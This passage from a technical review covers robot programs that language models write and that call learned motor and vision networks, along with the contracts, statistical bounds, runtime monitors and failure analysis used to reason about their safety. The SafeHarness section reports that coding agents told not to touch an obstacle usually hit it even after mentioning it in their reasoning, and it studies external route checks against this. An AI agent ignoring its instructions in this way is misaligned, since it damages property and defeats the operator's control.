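Fei and colleagues measured how sensitive VLAs are to the arm's initial pose. Changing it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97.1% to 37.2% and $\pi_0$'s from 94.2% to 6.6%. These drops may not be due to the pose alone, because *La-JEPA* (2026) and *GenPA* (2026) report that the released LIBERO-Plus evaluator appends the settings of each physical or visual change to the instruction. The extra text probably explains little of OpenVLA-OFT's 60-point drop, since rewriting the instructions lowered its success by only 16 points, but it could matter more for $\pi_0$.

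Disturbances in the middle of a task are a separate difficulty. *RoboRecover* (2026) tests whether a policy can correct a deviation and carry on. The network Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the conditions before the robot moves, but 52.1% on RoboRecover.

A skill can also succeed in a way that makes the next one fail. *Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) cites an experiment with nine grasping policies that each succeeded at its own task about 95% of the time. Success on the next task ranged from 0% to 78%, depending on which policy did the grasping. The moka-pot program has the same weakness. If the gripper lifts the pot by its lid, the correct answer to the question on line 13 is still "yes", but the pot may separate from the lid before it reaches the burner.

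The failures in Rui and colleagues' chained runs were of several kinds. They sorted 130 failed attempts from one round of the ten tasks, using the reasons that the vision-language model had given:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot reached the object but failed to grasp, operate or place it | 58 |
| The target was out of view, or the robot went to the wrong object | 37 |
| The robot stopped too far away for the next skill | 35 |

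The labels come from a model and not from people, so the counts are approximate.

### Conditions before and after a skill

An *exit condition* is what must be true for a skill to count as finished, and an *entry condition* is what must be true before it starts. Programs usually have exit conditions, such as the question on line 13, but they often start the next skill without checking whether the scene is ready for it.

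Rui and colleagues compared two exit conditions for moving to an object, using the same skills and starting scenes. The looser one only required the robot to reach the target's area. The stricter one, used in the round with the 130 failures, required the target to be within arm's reach. Under the stricter condition, the robot made 99 attempts to move to a target instead of 74, because the check sent it back more often. The number of attempts labeled as stopping too far away rose from 23 to 35, because the stricter check caught cases the looser one had let through. The robot completed one of the ten tasks, turning on the radio, under the stricter condition and none under the looser one. Most of the difficulty remained, because the usual problem was that the robot couldn't reach a suitable position, and a stricter check doesn't improve its ability to do so.

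Xu and colleagues' system, BATON, builds on the system in *Harness VLA* and adds conditions of three kinds. One is an entry condition for handing control to the VLA. In the moka-pot program, it could replace line 11:

```
if ask_vlm(wrist_image(), "Is the handle between the open fingers?") == "yes":
    grasp_skill("grasp the moka pot by the handle", timeout=20)
else:
    reposition_gripper()
```

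Another condition applies between two subtasks. For instance, opening a door may leave the gripper rotated, so BATON uses conventional motion control to turn it back before the next subtask begins. The remaining kind depends on what the robot has to do later. If the robot has to put an object into a narrow space, BATON chooses a grasp that leaves enough room for the gripper, even if another grasp would be just as good for lifting.

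BATON also changes how the agent learns a task. *Harness VLA*'s agent practices the whole task until an attempt succeeds. If a single stage takes $T$ attempts on average and the task has $K$ stages, the agent needs roughly $T^K$ attempts, because every stage has to succeed in the same run. BATON's agent practices the stages separately and then joins them, which takes roughly $KT$ attempts. With three attempts per stage and five stages, that is about 15 attempts instead of 243.

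Xu and colleagues compared BATON with Harness VLA on RoboMemArena, a set of 26 simulated household tasks with three to nine stages each. Both systems used the same VLA without further training, the same coding model and 20 practice runs per task. BATON completed 63.5% of the test runs and Harness VLA completed 23.1%. On tasks with hidden objects, which often require opening and closing drawers, BATON completed 50% and Harness VLA completed none.

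Part of this gain comes from the more efficient practice. To measure the effect of the conditions alone, Xu and colleagues removed one kind of condition at a time and kept the stage-by-stage practice. Task success fell by about two-fifths on average, and it fell most when they removed either of the two kinds that link one subtask to the next.

These conditions make more of the robot's behavior readable. A reader can see that the grasp won't start until the handle is between the fingers, and can object if that is the wrong requirement. But the program uses a model to check the condition from a camera image, which adds another model query and its potential errors. The conditions are also written in ordinary language, which is less exact than a formal contract.

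### Memory in the code, skills in the weights

Many VLAs choose each chunk of actions from the current images or a short recent history. This is a problem when the right action depends on something that happened earlier. Suppose a card shows a robot how many times to press a button, and someone then removes the card. After the first press, the scene looks the same whether the robot should press again or stop.

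HyMeS, the system Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) present in *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code*, stores the plan, the current stage and the number of completed presses as ordinary variables in a program. The VLA learns the pressing movement from demonstrations, after which its weights stay fixed. A coding agent improves the program by studying records of practice runs, but does not change it during evaluation.

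The program influences the VLA while it is computing its movements. The network creates a chunk by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. At each step, it outputs a direction $v_\theta$ in which to change the unfinished chunk $a^\tau$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 as the chunk takes shape. HyMeS adds a second term:

$$\hat{v} = v_\theta(a^\tau, \tau \mid o_t, \ell) + \lambda_t \nabla_{a^\tau} R(a^\tau, o_t; s_t)$$

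Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $\ell$ is the instruction and $s_t$ is the program's memory. The function $R$ is part of the program and scores how well a chunk fits the current stage. If that stage is to reach a button, $R$ is minus the squared distance between the button and where the gripper would end up after the chunk. The gradient $\nabla R$ points in the direction that raises the score fastest, so the added term pushes the chunk toward the button. The weight $\lambda_t$ shrinks as the gripper gets close, so the VLA mostly controls the contact.

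HyMeS also checks whether a press is complete. It regularly reads the robot's joint measurements and queries a vision-language model about recent camera frames, and either source can indicate completion. The program moves to the next stage when at least three of the last five checks are positive.

Zhao and colleagues tested HyMeS on 12 RoboMemArena tasks, where it completed 60.1% of runs, compared with 41.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$ alone. It also beat PrediMem, which combines a model-based planner with stored camera frames, by 14.5 percentage points. On three tasks with a physical robot, HyMeS raised the success rate from 25.7% to 57.1% with the same VLA weights. The researchers had chosen simulated tasks that $\pi_{0.5}$ had the motor skills to complete but sometimes failed because it lacked the history. The results therefore apply to tasks that need memory and aren't comparable with BATON's 63.5%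 on all 26 tasks.

A reader can find the target number of presses and the rule for moving on in a program like this. If the program moves on when its counter reaches three, the robot may not have pressed the button three times, because the checks that advance the counter can misdetect a press. The term $R$ guides the movement but doesn't fully determine it, since the network's own direction $v_\theta$ is still part of the sum.

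### What delegation adds and hides

Xu and colleagues also compared four systems on a physical arm that had to put two objects on a plate, with 20 trials on each of two versions of the task:

| System | What it does | Successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | The VLA does the whole task | 3 |
| Plain coding agent | Code directs the robot without a learned skill | 4 |
| Harness VLA | The agent hands contact to a VLA | 11 |
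| BATON | As above, with conditions around each skill | 19 |

The last three systems used the same language model. Using a VLA to handle contact raised successes from 4 to 11, but it also removed some information from the code. Code that directs a grasp through fixed control functions has to specify where the gripper goes and when it closes, and a reader can check those values. When the program calls a learned skill instead, the corresponding code is an instruction and a stopping condition.

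BATON's further gain came with more readable text, because its conditions specify when a skill may start and what state it must leave behind. Delegating more to learned skills therefore doesn't always make a program harder to read. *LiLo-VLA* (2026) describes another mixed design, combining conventional motion planning with learned skills. It succeeded in 69% of trials on long simulated tasks, compared with 28% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

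RoboDuo's results on LIBERO-PRO suggest how much a program's success can depend on the networks it calls. Wang and colleagues used the same small language model to write programs for two sets of VLAs, and averaged the success rates over changed tasks and changed object positions. The programs succeeded in 39.3% of trials with VLAs based on $\pi_{0.5}$ and in 5.7% with VLAs based on X-VLA. When GPT-6 Astra replaced the small model as both the programmer and the judge of each step, success with the $\pi_{0.5}$ networks rose to 41.5%, or to 43.0% with additional planning and control functions. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from fewer trials. In this experiment, changing the motor networks made a difference of about 34 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for changing the model that wrote and checked the programs.

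## Guarantees that hold only if the networks meet a specification

A program's code alone determines very little about physical outcomes, so any firm claim about them requires assumptions about the networks. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes those assumptions explicit. Engineers write a *contract* for each callee, stating what it guarantees about its result or effect if its inputs meet certain conditions. They prove that the control code is safe if every callee meets its contract, and they gather evidence about the callees separately.

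For text-settled properties, an imaginary opponent could choose any return value or effect that the declarations allow. Contracts take away some of those choices. If $C_i$ is the set of functions that meet the contract for callee $f_i$, the argument has two parts:

$$\forall g_1 \in C_1, \dots, \forall g_k \in C_k,\ \forall w \in W:\quad P[g_1, \dots, g_k] \text{ started in } w \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

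$$f_i \in C_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Together, the two lines imply that the real program satisfies $\varphi$. A person can establish the first from the code and the contracts alone. The second is a claim about neural networks, and the evidence for it comes mostly from tests.

### A proof about a hot burner

Suppose that the stove is a portable burner, already hot, and that people move it around. The program can't use the fixed coordinates on line 1, so it finds the burner with a network and checks its path before moving the arm above the pot:

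```
burner = locate(image, depth, "portable burner")
path = plan_path(arm_position(), above_pot)
if min_distance(path, burner) >= 0.15 + 0.03:
    follow(path)
else:
    return "path too close to the burner"
```

All distances are horizontal and in meters. The burner has a radius of 0.09 and the gripper extends 0.06 from its center, so the gripper is clear of the burner whenever their centers are more than $r = 0.15$ apart. The code adds a margin of $m = 0.03$.

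The proof needs two contracts. `locate` must return a position $\hat{b}$ within $e = 2$ cm of the burner's true center $b$, and `follow` must keep the gripper within $t = 0.5$ cm of the path. `min_distance` is ordinary geometry, which a programmer can verify. Let $x$ be the gripper's position at any moment of the movement and $x'$ the nearest point on the path. The code has checked that $x'$ is at least $r + m$ from $\hat{b}$, so the triangle inequality gives

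$$|x - b| \ \geq\ |x' - \hat{b}| - |x - x'| - |\hat{b} - b| \ \geq\ r + m - t - e$$

With these numbers, the centers stay at least 15.5 cm apart, and the gripper clears the burner by at least 5 mm. If the arm follows its path exactly, any margin larger than $e$ is enough. But if `locate` is wrong by 4 cm, the guaranteed distance falls to 13.5 cm, and the gripper could reach 1.5 cm over the edge of the burner, even though the code is the same.

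The proof covers only this movement. The grasping skill that starts on line 11 needs its own contract, such as never moving the gripper more than 10 cm from its starting position. Engineers can enforce that limit with code between the skill and the motors, but the program must also start the skill with the gripper far enough from the burner.

### Perception contracts

The contract for `locate` sets the same error limit everywhere, although a real network may make larger errors in glare or at a distance. *Perception contracts* allow the limit to vary. Hsieh, Astorga, Mitra and others developed them for cars that use a camera to stay in their lane, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to aircraft that land by camera and drones that race through gates.

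Let $h(x, v)$ be what the network reports when the true state is $x$ and the surroundings, such as the lighting, are $v$. A perception contract $M$ gives each true state a set $M(x)$ of acceptable reports and has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance:* $h(x, v)$ lies in $M(x)$ for every state and every kind of surroundings under consideration.
- *Correctness:* the system meets its safety requirement even if the network is free to report anything in $M(x)$.

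For the burner, $M(b)$ is a disc with a radius of 2 cm around the true center. A larger disc would make it easier for the network to meet the specification but harder to guarantee that the program is correct, since a 3 cm margin doesn't cover a 5 cm error.

Engineers can't test conformance in every state, so Li and colleagues estimate it from samples. Their algorithm draws $n$ combinations of state and surroundings, runs the network on each, and fits a center and a radius for $M(x)$ so that the chosen share of reports falls inside. To be confident with probability $1 - \delta$ that the true share is at most $\epsilon$ below the measured one, it uses

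$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For 99% confidence and a gap of 5 percentage points, that is 921 samples, and for a gap of 1 point it is about 23,000. The formula assumes that somebody fixed the contract before drawing the samples, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. A fresh set of images would give a sounder check.

If the resulting contract is too loose to prove safety, another algorithm narrows the range of surroundings and starting positions and tries again. Under certain assumptions, it ends with either a proof for the remaining conditions or a counterexample. The landing system guides an aircraft from 2,300 meters away down a 3° slope to the runway. The analysis identified the weather and approaches for which landing is provably safe, as well as conditions, such as a low sun, that could make it unsafe.

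A running program can't look up $M(x)$, because it has only the network's report, not the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) addresses this by learning an error limit for each reported value. The burner program could then use a wider margin for the kinds of reported positions that tend to be inaccurate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also works backward from an observation, using a perception contract to infer how uncertain the true state is.

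### TaxiNet as a table of errors

A contract can also state how often each error occurs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses such a contract for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the center line and its heading angle. A simple controller then steers the plane straight, left or right.

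Analyzing a 24-layer network together with every picture a camera might take is impractical, so the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They rounded TaxiNet's outputs to five positions and three headings, then used 11,108 labeled images to count how often each true value led to each estimate. The rounded estimates were correct for 62.39% of positions and 69.99% of headings. For headings, the table is:

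| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The tables, the controller and a simplified model of the plane's movement form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. PRISM, a program for analyzing such chains, computes the probability that the plane ends up more than 8 meters from the center line or turns more than 35° away from it.

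We can work out the first two steps by hand. Suppose the plane is on the center line and heading straight. If we multiply the position and heading probabilities, as the published model does, the controller correctly goes straight 61% of the time, wrongly turns right 27% and wrongly turns left 12%. In the model, a right turn puts the plane to the right of the line and heading right, and a second right turn would take it past 35°. The controller makes this second mistake 3.7% of the time, so the plane turns too far in about 1% of runs after two decisions.

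Păsăreanu and colleagues also extracted rules that link patterns of activity inside TaxiNet to errors of more than 1 meter or 5°, and used them as a guard. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of rejected images in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and TaxiNet's accuracy on those rose to 65.78% for positions and 76% for headings. The computed risk of leaving the safe range also fell.

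The published code aborts after ten failures, which has a probability of $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million, for each decision. This figure assumes that the ten pictures are independent, but pictures taken moments apart in the same fog would probably fail together. The table has a zero because TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The tool FACT can account for this kind of sampling error, but it couldn't analyze more than four steps within two hours, while PRISM analyzed 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

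The analysis also assumes that images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives excerpts from separate tables of TaxiNet's estimates in bright and dark conditions. When the plane is on the center line and heading straight, 964 of 1,056 estimates are correct in the bright excerpt, compared with 499 of 1,147 in the dark one. A safety figure computed from the bright table would therefore be a poor guide to safety in the dark.

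### How error rates add up over a run

If a network meets its contract 98% of the time, a proof that assumes the contract always holds does not apply to every run. It still gives a lower limit on how often the program is safe. Let $B_i$ be the event that call $i$ breaks its contract. The *union bound* states that

$$P(\text{no call breaks its contract}) \ \geq\ 1 - \sum_i P(B_i)$$

This is true however the failures depend on one another. With a 2% failure rate for each call, the results are:

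| Calls in one run | Union bound | If failures are independent | If all failures fall in the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 90.4% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 83.4% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 36.4% | 98% |

If each network call meets its contract 98% of the time, all the contracts in a program with five calls hold at least 90% of the time. Assuming the failures are independent would hardly raise that figure. With fifty calls in a loop, there is no useful guarantee, because all the contracts could hold together anywhere from 0 to 98% of the time. The program may be safe more often than all its contracts hold, because not every broken contract causes harm.

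The middle row is the moka-pot program, which makes at most three attempts and calls three networks in each. The code therefore limits it to nine calls, and the 82% bound depends on that limit. A `while` loop with no limit would have no such bound.

A 90% bound over fifty calls requires each call to break its contract at most 0.2% of the time. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 tests without a failure, compared with about 150 for a rate of 2%. On a physical robot, testing one network this way could take weeks.

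### Prediction sets in place of single answers

A network can also return several possible answers when the correct one is uncertain. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for deciding how many. Engineers run the network on labeled examples, record the score it gives each correct answer, and choose a cutoff that about 98% of those scores reach, with a small correction for sample size. The network then returns every answer whose score reaches the cutoff. If new cases come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, the returned set contains the correct answer at least 98% of the time on average, a percentage called the *coverage*.

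*Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) extends the method to whole programs. It uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values. Each network call returns a prediction set, and the program computes a set containing every result those values could produce. In tests on programs that process handwritten digits or everyday photographs, the final sets reached the required coverage and stayed reasonably small.

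*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that counts the entries above 5 in a handwritten ledger. The network returns a set of possible digits for each entry, in this case {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The program returns {2, 3}, because the count is 2 if the second digit is 0 and 3 if it is 8, and the third digit is above 5 either way. If each set has at least a 98% chance of containing the true digit, then by the union bound {2, 3} has at least a 92% chance of containing the true count.

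The four sets allow only four combinations, but five digits with four candidates each would allow 1,024. Software can work faster by replacing each set with a range, but the final answer may then be less precise. For example, the set {0, 8} becomes the range from 0 to 8, which includes seven digits that weren't in the network's set.

Combining a separate guarantee for each call also runs into the problem with the fifty calls. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (2023) found that calibrating each module separately was not enough to describe a whole system's uncertainty. In *QUASAR* (2025), Mell, Zhang and colleagues instead calibrate the whole program. They set a cutoff for each network, then adjust all the cutoffs by a common factor until the final answers reach the target on held-out tasks. If a condition in the program might be either true or false, the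 software runs both branches and keeps the results of each. GPT-5 wrote the programs, which answered questions about photographs or carried out an assistant's tasks, such as handling email.

The target was an error rate of at most 10%. On average, the correct answer was missing from 7.9% of the answer sets for photographs and 8.6% of those for assistant tasks, although the second figure varied widely between random splits of the data. The results were less specific in exchange, since the programs returned more than one answer for 58.2% of the photograph questions and 84.1% of the assistant tasks.

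A robot can't run both branches, because it can't place the pot and also open the gripper over the counter. Searches found no published system that carries prediction sets through robot code written by a language model. Such a program would need a branch for uncertainty:

```
answers = ask_set(image, "Is the gripper holding the moka pot?")
if answers == {"yes"}:
    place_at(BURNER)
elif answers == {"no"}:
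    open_gripper()
else:
    hold_still_and_ask_a_person()
```

If 58% of answers were uncertain, as in the photograph questions, the person would be busy.

### Whether the contracts can be written and tested

The contract for `locate` is easy to state because anyone can check a position with a tape measure. A contract for detecting a moka pot is harder to state. It might require the detector to return a region exactly when the image contains a moka pot, but no line of code defines which pixel patterns show a moka pot. Software that could check the contract on every image would itself be a correct detector, so the program could call it instead.

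This objection rules out a complete formal check, but people can still label a sample of images. A measurable substitute would require the detector to agree with human labels on at least 98% of pictures from this camera in this kitchen. *Conformal Prediction Meets Test-Time Uncertainty in Vision Foundation Models*, by Liu and Mohanty, reports an initial study of this kind that applies conformal prediction to the open-vocabulary models CLIPSeg and Grounding DINO. The substitute is weaker than the original contract because it takes the labelers' judgment as the truth and doesn't cover other kitchens.

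An error rate measured on test images may not hold even for later moments in the same run, because the program's own actions change what the camera sees. Suppose the detector violates its specification on 1% of images with an upright pot and 20% of images with a pot on its side. If 5% of the test images show a pot on its side, the overall rate is just under 2%. But the program makes a second attempt only after a failed grasp, which can knock the pot over. If the pot is on its side at the start of half of the second attempts, the detector violates its specification on 10.5% of them, about five times the rate on the test images.

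Engineers can reduce this problem by collecting the test images while the program runs, but they have to collect them again when a coding agent rewrites the program. A perception contract also helps, because it sets a separate limit for each state. The limit for a pot on its side doesn't depend on how often pots fall over, as long as the data included enough fallen pots.

Networks may also fail together. Many vision systems share a *backbone*, a large pretrained network that turns the image into features, and a weakness there could affect every callee built on it. Searches found no measurement of how often this happens in robot programs. The 27% overlap between Gemini's and Gemma's errors in FailBench is some evidence that networks fail together, since if each model erred independently on about a quarter of the attempts, their errors would overlap by only about 14%. The two models come from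 the same company, but even unrelated models might share errors if some recordings are hard for all models.

Shared failures don't invalidate the union bound, and they can help when every call has to be right, as the last column of the earlier table shows. They do the most harm when one network checks another. Suppose a detector is wrong 2% of the time. If a second network checks its output and misses 10% of the errors, regardless of their kind, wrong detections get through 0.2% of the time. If both networks make the same mistakes, such as confusing a kettle with a moka pot, the second network misses every error and the rate stays at 2%.

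### Monitoring the assumptions during the run

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, argues that testing and fault prevention before deployment are often not enough to ensure the safety of systems that rely on learned perception. It describes monitors that check for faults while a system runs.

The burner program could check its estimates by locating the burner from two camera positions and comparing the results. If both estimates are within 2 cm of the true center, as the specification requires, they can be at most 4 cm apart. If they are farther apart, at least one violates the specification, and the program can stop the arm. The check can miss errors, since both estimates could be 5 cm off in the same direction.

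A proof may rest on several assumptions, each with its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) combines the monitors' confidence levels, by multiplying them or taking a weighted average, to estimate the chance that the proof applies at that moment. On a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety better than the individual ones. The estimates are reliable only under certain conditions, including that a broken assumption usually leads to a failure.

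### Code that checks every route

Engineers can also reduce the number of contracts they need by having ordinary code check a network's commands before the robot carries them out. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS, a safety layer of this kind for VLAs. AEGIS edits each command as little as possible to keep the robot within a region it treats as safe, and they claim theoretical guarantees for it. To test it, they created SafeLIBERO, which adds an obstacle to LIBERO tasks and records whether the robot moves the obstacle by more than 1 mm.

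Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, used the same benchmark to test coding agents that can call a VLA. The prompt told the agent not to touch the obstacle, but the agent usually hit it even after mentioning it in its reasoning. SafeHarness adds two checks that don't rely on the agent remembering the instruction.

Before each movement, SAM 3 draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the language model proposes a route as a series of points. Separate code rejects the route if the gripper, or anything it is holding, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the language model must then propose another. The same code checks each segment again just before the arm moves. If the gripper would come within 2 cm of the obstacle at the point of contact, the software selects the approach that keeps the gripper farthest from the obstacle. The VLA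 takes over only when the gripper is within 3 cm of the target.

The results below cover 32 tasks. The four versions of the coding agent all used GPT-6 Astra, with ten runs per task:

| System | Tasks completed | Obstacle undisturbed |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone ($\pi_{0.5}$) | 57.8% | 17.1% |
| VLA with AEGIS | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| Coding agent without the checks | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Coding agent with the contact check only | 56.9% | 49.4% |
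| Coding agent with the route check only | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| SafeHarness, with both checks | 81.2% | 91.9% |

The checks made far more difference than the choice of language model. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, SafeHarness left the obstacle undisturbed in 86.9% of runs, 5 points less than with GPT-6 Astra. Removing both checks from the GPT-6 Astra agent lowered that rate by 57.5 points. The robot also completed more tasks with the checks, so they didn't make it overly cautious. In 40 trials on a physical arm, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, the obstacles stayed in place 82.5% of the time with the checks and 45% without them.

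AEGIS has a theoretical guarantee, but the obstacle moved in 31% of its runs. Either an assumption behind the guarantee, such as having an accurate position for the obstacle, failed in those runs, or the guarantee covers less than the benchmark measures.

SafeHarness makes no such formal claim, but its route check has the same structure as the burner proof. If the code is correct, no route it accepts comes within 12 cm of the obstacle's box, whatever the language model proposes. SAM 3 supplied the box, though, so a conclusion about the obstacle itself also needs a contract for how far the box can be from the real object. The margin allows for an error of several centimeters, but not for a missing box or one around the wrong object. The route check also doesn't cover the final movement, when the gripper descends and the VLA controls the fingers. The obstacle still moved in 26 of the 320 runs,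 and a reader couldn't tell from the code which of these gaps was responsible.

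## Finding which part caused a failure or a success

To explain one of those 26 runs, an investigator would start with its execution trace. With a record of the boxes that SAM 3 returned and the camera images, the investigator could often tell a missing box from a careless final grasp.

### What a trace adds to the code

Comparing a trace with the camera images shows whether the detector found the pot or mistook a kettle for it, but not why it made that mistake. The trace also records only what happened, so it can't show whether the run would have succeeded if the detector had found the pot.

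In one of Fu and colleagues' simulated tasks, a program had to take a green cube off a red one and restack them. It called `sample_grasp_pose('red cube')` to find where to grip it, and nothing in that line looks wrong. The log showed that the function had returned a point about 10 cm from the robot's base, although the cube was about 70 cm away. In response, the language model added a rule that rejects any grasp within 20 cm of the base and aims at the cube's position instead. The log didn't show what had produced the bad point, so the rule doesn't fix the cause, and a bad grasp 30 cm from the base would still get through.

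ASPIRE's agents debug their programs from much fuller traces. Li and colleagues report in their survey that, on LIBERO-PRO, ASPIRE's execution engine and skill library together raised average success from 14% to 62%. Evolutionary search added another 10 percentage points. The engine also reruns candidate repairs, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the 48-point gain came from the traces.

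People can also use traces to count the causes of failure. Each function in VisProg produces a visual summary of its inputs and outputs, and the software joins these into a page that people can read from top to bottom. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) inspected about 100 samples for each of four tasks. On GQA, wrong programs were the most common source of error and affected 16% of the samples. On NLVR2, which has sentences about pairs of photographs, they estimated that a better question-answering network could improve performance by up to 24%.

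VisProg correctly answered about half of the GQA questions and 62% of the NLVR2 questions. If the inspected samples were typical, wrong programs caused roughly a third of the errors on GQA, and the question-answering network was involved in nearly two-thirds of the errors on NLVR2. A reader who checked only the programs' logic would have missed most of the errors on both tasks. These results are for GPT-3 and the vision networks of 2022, and the exact shares would be different today.

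The estimate for NLVR2 is an upper bound because a person reading a trace blames the function that returned the first wrong value, but a later step might have failed even if that value had been correct.

Gupta and Kembhavi also rewrote instructions after looking at the traces, for instance changing "item" to "kitchen appliance" to give the detector a better phrase. Rewriting raised the score for finding and naming objects from 63.7 to 75.7 and the accuracy of image editing from 59.8% to 66.4%. They wrote the new instructions after seeing the failures on the same images, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. The original failure could be blamed on the detector, which couldn't match "item" to the right object, on the program, which passed the word on, or on the person who chose the word.

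### Locating the stage of a failure

Knowing when a run went wrong helps identify which part caused the failure. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) divides 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot into checkpoints. Of these, 72 record whether a gripper reached a relevant place, and 55 record whether something the task requires happened. If a gripper reaches a pot's handle but the pot never leaves the table, the run failed somewhere between reaching and lifting.

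The agents in this benchmark succeeded in 184 of 675 attempts. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts. Common problems included aligning the gripper with an object, keeping hold of it and judging whether the task was finished. Some attempts failed even though the robot completed the motions it was told to make, so a log that recorded only whether each motion finished could show no errors. The benchmark provides no separate detector or grasping network. Because the same model picks out points in the images and writes the code, we can use the checkpoints to find when an attempt failed, but not to trace the failure to a particular network.

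Fu and colleagues report two stages separately for a mobile robot that had to find a radio and pick it up. They compared programs by human experts, programs that a model wrote in a single attempt, and CaP-Agent0, an agent that revises its program after seeing the results. Each had 25 trials:

| Program | Reached the radio | Picked it up | Picked it up, as a share of runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
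| Human experts | 88% | 36% | 41% |
| Model, single attempt | 72% | 24% | 33% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 80% | 56% | 70% |

CaP-Agent0 reached the radio slightly less often than the experts' program but picked it up more often. Fu and colleagues trace many of the failed grasps to how the other programs had driven the robot. Those programs often drove so close that the radio was hidden or out of the camera's view, which led to poor grasps or none at all. CaP-Agent0 moved the robot to get a better view.

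### Replacing a network's output with the truth

CaP-Agent0 did badly on a LIBERO-PRO task that required putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. It succeeded in 1 of 50 trials when the objects' positions were swapped. When a program prompted SAM 3 with "alphabet soup can", the network often outlined a can of tomato sauce. Fu and colleagues also describe grasps at awkward angles and an arm that knocked over neighboring objects, so correct outlines from SAM 3 would remove only one of these problems.

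*Ground-truth substitution* means replacing a callee's output with the correct value, to measure how much of the failure was due to that callee. In a simulator, the correct value is available because the software stores the position of every object. Let $s(P[f])$ be the success rate of program $P$ when it uses the network $f$, and let $f^*$ be a function that always returns the correct value. The effect of the substitution is

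$$\Delta_f = s(P[f^*]) - s(P[f])$$

The engineer changes one callee and keeps the program, the other callees and the starting scenes the same. The engineer then has to run the program again rather than edit the old trace, because a different detection sends the arm somewhere else and changes every image after that.

$\Delta_f$ differs from the network's error rate. A detector that is often wrong can have a $\Delta_f$ of zero, either because its errors are harmless or because the grasp fails regardless. $\Delta_f$ can also be negative. Li and colleagues describe an invented scene in which a program aims at the center of the moka pot's mask, so the fingers close on empty air beside the handle. A perfect mask would not help, because the fault is in the program. But if fine-tuning on task success had led the detector to return only the handle, the program would work, and substituting the correct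 mask of the whole pot would make it fail.

### CaP-X and its tiers

Fu and colleagues built ground-truth substitution into CaP-X. Their benchmark gives language models different functions and different kinds of feedback in eight *tiers*:

| Tier | Functions | Perception | Feedback between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact simulator state | None |
| S2 | High-level | Neural networks | None |
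| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Neural networks | None |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | Neural networks | None |
| M1 | High-level | Neural networks | Printed output and error messages |
| M2 | High-level | Neural networks | As in M1, plus camera images |
| M3 | High-level | Neural networks | As in M1, plus a written description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | Neural networks | As in M3 |

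A high-level function might return an object's position and orientation in one call. With the low-level functions, the program has to segment the image, convert pixels to points in space and calculate the robot's joint angles. In S1, the high-level functions read masks and positions directly from the simulator, while in S2 they compute them from camera and depth images.

The experiment covered 12 models and seven tasks, with 100 trials of each task per tier. The restacking task ran only in the tiers with feedback, because models that wrote a single program didn't check how the cubes were arranged at the start. The average success rate across models rose at each step from S4 to S1. The last step is the substitution, so perception errors were causing some failures even when the programs used ready-made functions.

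The models write a new program in every trial, so comparing S1 with S2 means comparing two groups of programs rather than the same programs run twice. This is enough to measure an average difference but not to explain any single failure. No tier combines low-level functions with exact simulator state, so the results can't show whether perfect perception would help more or less when the program has to do the geometry itself.

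The tiers with feedback test which parts of a record a model can use. Printed output and error messages helped most models. Adding raw camera images made results worse than text alone, but adding a written description of the changes improved them. Fu and colleagues suspect that training rarely teaches models to combine code with images of physical work. Newer models may handle images better. The descriptions come from a vision-language model, which can also be wrong about what happened. Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions and this feedback (M4) than with high-level functions and a single attempt (S2).

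### Replacing the program

An experimenter can also keep the networks and replace the program. Seven of CaP-X's authors wrote reference programs with the same functions the models had, and debugged them for anywhere from a few hours to three weeks per task. Their programs averaged 88.5% in the tiers without feedback. For three tasks, Fu and colleagues compare these experts with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning:

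| Who wrote the program | Lift a cube | Stack two cubes | Wipe up a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
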